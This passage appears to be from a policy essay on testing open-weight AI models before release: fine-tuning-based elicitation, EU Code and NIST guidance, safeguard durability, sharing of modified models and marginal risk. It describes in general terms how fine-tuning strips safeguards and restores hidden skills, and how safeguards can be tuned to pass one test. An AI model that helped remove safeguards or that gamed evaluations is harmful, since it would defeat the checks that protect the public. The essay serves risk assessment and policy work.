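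Tse and colleagues want developers to pair worst-case analysis with marginal-risk analysis before releasing a model. The worst-case analysis includes simulated tampering, audits with full access to the weights, and checks on whether the safeguards survive modification. The marginal-risk analysis compares the model with what people can already use. A model that outperforms the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them would get standardised tests, and one well behind them would get simplified tests.

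Matching the amount of testing to a model's apparent ability has a weakness. If the developer judges from the as-released score that its model is well behind, it will run only simplified tests, which are the least likely to show that fine-tuning would close the gap.

Under the framework, developers must also repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, post-training, tools or method of release. Depending on the results, they publish the weights, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it. If a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, its developer has to rely on hosting platforms, defenders and other outsiders to limit the harm.

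### What official guidance says about elicitation

The European Union has the most detailed official text. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will do so. Signatories agree to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computing power at test time.

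Signatories to the Code must at least match the elicitation abilities of the malicious actors in the scenario they are assessing. A developer that plans for a lone novice therefore has a lower minimum than one that plans for a professional team, though the state-of-the-art requirement applies to both. Evaluators must have enough time and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already cleared or they cannot find anyone qualified.

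Outsiders can use these commitments to judge developers, including those that haven't signed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the commitments with the elicitation work that eight developers report, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

US guidance is less demanding but more explicit about the limits of a test. In January 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It recommends that evaluators get the highest score they can through prompts, software, fine-tuning or other means. When they interpret the result, they should allow for any additional effort or resources an adversary could put in. NIST also suggests a margin of safety, partly because people may learn new ways to improve or misuse a model after its release.

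The same draft suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This saves money, but a clearly low score on a cheap test of the model as released could end the process before anyone has tried fine-tuning it.

In late 2026, NIST opened another draft, on evaluating how much advanced AI helps people, for comment until 22 February 2027. The US government has also been running a voluntary safety review of AI models, which apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

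The UK AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments covers fine-tuning as well as prompts and tools. According to Casper and colleagues, the institute also included tests of modified models in a 2025 overview of ways to manage open-weight risk.

Neither the Code's section on elicitation nor NIST's recommendations for capability tests specifies what material evaluators should use for fine-tuning. An evaluator could follow both without finding out whether a few easy examples from the field would have been enough to bring out a model's expert abilities.

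### What testers do not yet know how to do

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, four of which concern testing modified models. One is that nobody knows which modifications to test. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, but people can also compress a model, merge it with another or alter its internal activity as it runs.

Casper and colleagues also describe "capability overhangs", in which a simple change makes a model much better than its advertised scores suggest. They note that fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, has had this effect. They add that researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models. The worry about easy examples is a special case of this problem.

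Testing every possible attack would take too much computing power. Even ordinary fine-tuning involves many choices, and several studies have found that the contents of the training set strongly affect the result. Researchers can't yet say which attacks a good test must include and which are redundant.

Researchers haven't settled on how to measure the difficulty of an attack. Some count training steps, while others measure the amount of text, computing power or human effort required. Counting steps can make a defence look stronger than it is, because thousands of them may take only minutes.

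It also matters who does the testing. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams have tried to break these defences, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. These figures are in different units, but they suggest that a developer's own tests can make its safeguards look more durable than they are. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common standards, developers may also be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on a particular test.

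Some of these problems get worse as the number of models grows. Hosting platforms carry so many modified models that they struggle to find the ones that break their rules, and fine-tuning each one to see what an adversary could make it do would cost far more than testing it as uploaded.

### Whether an expensive test covers cheap efforts

If a team with a million dollars can't push a model above the danger threshold, it follows that poorer adversaries will fail too only if the team's methods worked at least as well as cheaper ones would have. The team could afford to try anything that a person with a hundred dollars could, but its budget doesn't show that it did.

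Suppose the team in the invented case trains the model on expensive expert material and raises its score from 62 to 66, below the threshold of 70. If a small set of introductory questions would have raised the score to 71, the team has cleared a model that someone with much less money could push over the threshold. The team could easily have afforded to try those questions too.

Experiments on harmless subjects give some reason to take this possibility seriously. More training data, or better-looking data, does not always produce a better model. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the worked solutions supplied with a maths benchmark, the models' scores fell. In experiments with deliberately hidden skills, a single relevant example restored abilities that training against refusals had not restored.

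A competent team would notice if training made the model worse and try something else. In the 2024 experiment, hard examples usually worked at least as well as the same number of easy ones. A team that trains on good material from the field and tries several methods has therefore probably covered most approaches that take few resources. This conclusion is much weaker when the test consists of one large training run, or when the training only removes refusals.

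Adversaries also have more time. An evaluator may have a few weeks, while anyone who downloads the model can keep experimenting for years and use techniques discovered after the test. NIST's margin of safety is meant to allow for this. The EU Code's minimum standard, that evaluators match the elicitation abilities of likely adversaries, addresses it less directly, since a skilled team can meet that standard without having tried what a novice would try.

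If a million dollars' worth of training takes the model to 74, a person with little money may still be unable to get there. That is less reassuring if someone who can pay for the training shares the resulting model.

### When one group does the work for everyone

Suppose it costs $100,000 to give a model a dangerous skill. A low-resource adversary can't afford that, but if someone else pays for it and publishes the modified weights, anyone can use the model with only a copy of the weights and a computer that can run them.

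NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that adversaries could remove an open model's safeguards and then distribute the result freely. Casper and colleagues report that people have since fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They add that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found some models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Most of this evidence concerns models that are more willing to do harmful things, and less of it concerns models with new expert skills.

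If people share modified models, the price of training examples matters less than the worry about easy examples assumes. A group that can afford expert material could do the work once for everybody. Cheap examples would still matter, because they would let more groups attempt the modification and so make it more likely that one of them shares the result. If n groups can make the modification and each has an independent chance p of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is

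1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% for 20 groups and more than 99% for 500. These numbers are invented, and real groups influence one another, but the example shows how lower costs could help even people who never train a model themselves.

Several things could limit this. A group that means harm may prefer to keep its model private, since publishing it would attract attention and give defenders a copy to study. Hosting platforms can remove dangerous versions if they find them. A beginner may not be able to tell whether a model advertised as an expert is any good. The largest models are also expensive to run, even when the weights are free.

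These limits apply less to people who modify a model for legitimate reasons, such as the biology start-up in METR's example, which has little reason to hide its work and may want people to use it. Under the EU rules, as Tse and colleagues describe them, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk can take on a developer's duties. This gives the authorities some power over an identifiable business, but an anonymous uploader is much harder to reach. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

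### The cost of testing and the danger of publishing methods

Worst-case tests need computing power, specialists and time, which small developers may be short of. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that regulators should ask for useful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. If two tests are equally effective, a regulator should prefer the less burdensome one. Mougán and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet have a good way to decide which tests are equally effective. They want evaluators to record how well each test works and how burdensome it is, so that others can compare tests.

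Tse and colleagues limit the cost by applying their framework only to models near the frontier. The EU Code lets small companies ask the EU's AI Office for help, and it requires less work for models no riskier than one that has already passed. These measures answer much of the objection, since most open-weight releases are not close to the frontier. The cost is harder to dismiss for a small company with a very capable model, but its release could also do the most harm if nobody tests it properly.

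A more serious objection is that testing could create the danger it is meant to detect. Evaluators who find a cheap way to improve a model's hazardous skills have produced something an adversary would want. In ordinary software security, researchers can often tell a company about a flaw and wait for a fix before they publish. NIST advises evaluators to consider how quickly a developer could fix a flaw once it becomes public. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot fix their copies.

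This is a reason to test before release, while the developer can still act on the result, and to be careful about what to publish. NIST recommends sharing as much about data and methods as possible without endangering the public. Signatories to the EU Code keep detailed records for the AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries that omit anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

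Secrecy makes it harder to catch mistakes or exaggerated claims, which is why Casper and colleagues want open evaluations and fuller reporting. Secrecy and openness conflict less over scores than over methods, because a developer can report how much a model improved without explaining how to repeat the improvement. But a reader who sees only the scores can't judge whether the evaluators tried the right methods, which is the main question about any reassuring result. Confidential review by a government or an independent evaluator solves part of the problem, if the reviewer has enough access and can publish unwelcome conclusions.

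### What the benefits of open weights change

Some supporters of open weights argue that restrictions can make people less safe. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that outsiders may not notice when a closed model goes wrong, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. More people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build defences. NVIDIA sells chips that run these models, so it has an interest in their spread, but Tse and colleagues make similar points. They add that defenders can run open models on their own machines and test them with the same tools an attacker would use.

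These benefits don't make an unmeasured gain any smaller. If outsiders discover after publication that a model can score 74, their work may improve the next model and help defenders prepare, but it can't undo the release. The benefits matter when the developer decides how much risk to accept. In the invented case, lowering the threshold to 60 would block the model and deny it to legitimate users even if the true gain were only 5 points.

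*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety and the risk in context, so that developers could share more capable models under the right conditions. Tse and colleagues favour staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads when full publication would be too risky. These arrangements keep some of the benefits of openness and give testers more time to look for what they missed. But they are a real loss for people who cannot get approval, and the controls on a download fail if anyone leaks it.

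### Marginal risk and small increases

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. This is a strong objection to relying on a fixed threshold alone, because if a freely available model can already reach 74 after fine-tuning, withholding another with the same score may achieve very little.

Evaluators have to fine-tune both models in the same way before comparing them. Suppose the best existing open-weight model scores 68 after fine-tuning, and a new one scores 62 as released and 74 after the same fine-tuning. Comparing 62 with 68 would suggest that the new model adds nothing, but it raises the best available score by 6 points. Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

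Small increases can also add up. Four releases that each add 3 points would raise the best available score from 62 to 74. Tse and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Such reviews are important because their proposal uses closed models as a yardstick. As closed models improve, an open model can stay well behind them and qualify for simplified tests, even though it is more capable than models that needed intensive testing a year earlier.

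A fixed threshold of 70 would stop the release that reaches 71. But one developer's restraint does little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model a month later. Each company's release may make only a small difference, while all of them together produce an increase that perhaps none of them would have chosen. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for judging the effect of one release than for setting a policy for many developers.

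The EU Code partly addresses the risk that small increases in capability will add up across models. It allows signatories to disregard minor increases over a "safe reference model" if they do not materially raise the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the full risk assessment itself. A developer therefore can't approve a model because it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, then use it as the reference for the next one. Small increases can still add up across models that each pass a full assessment, or across releases by companies that never signed.
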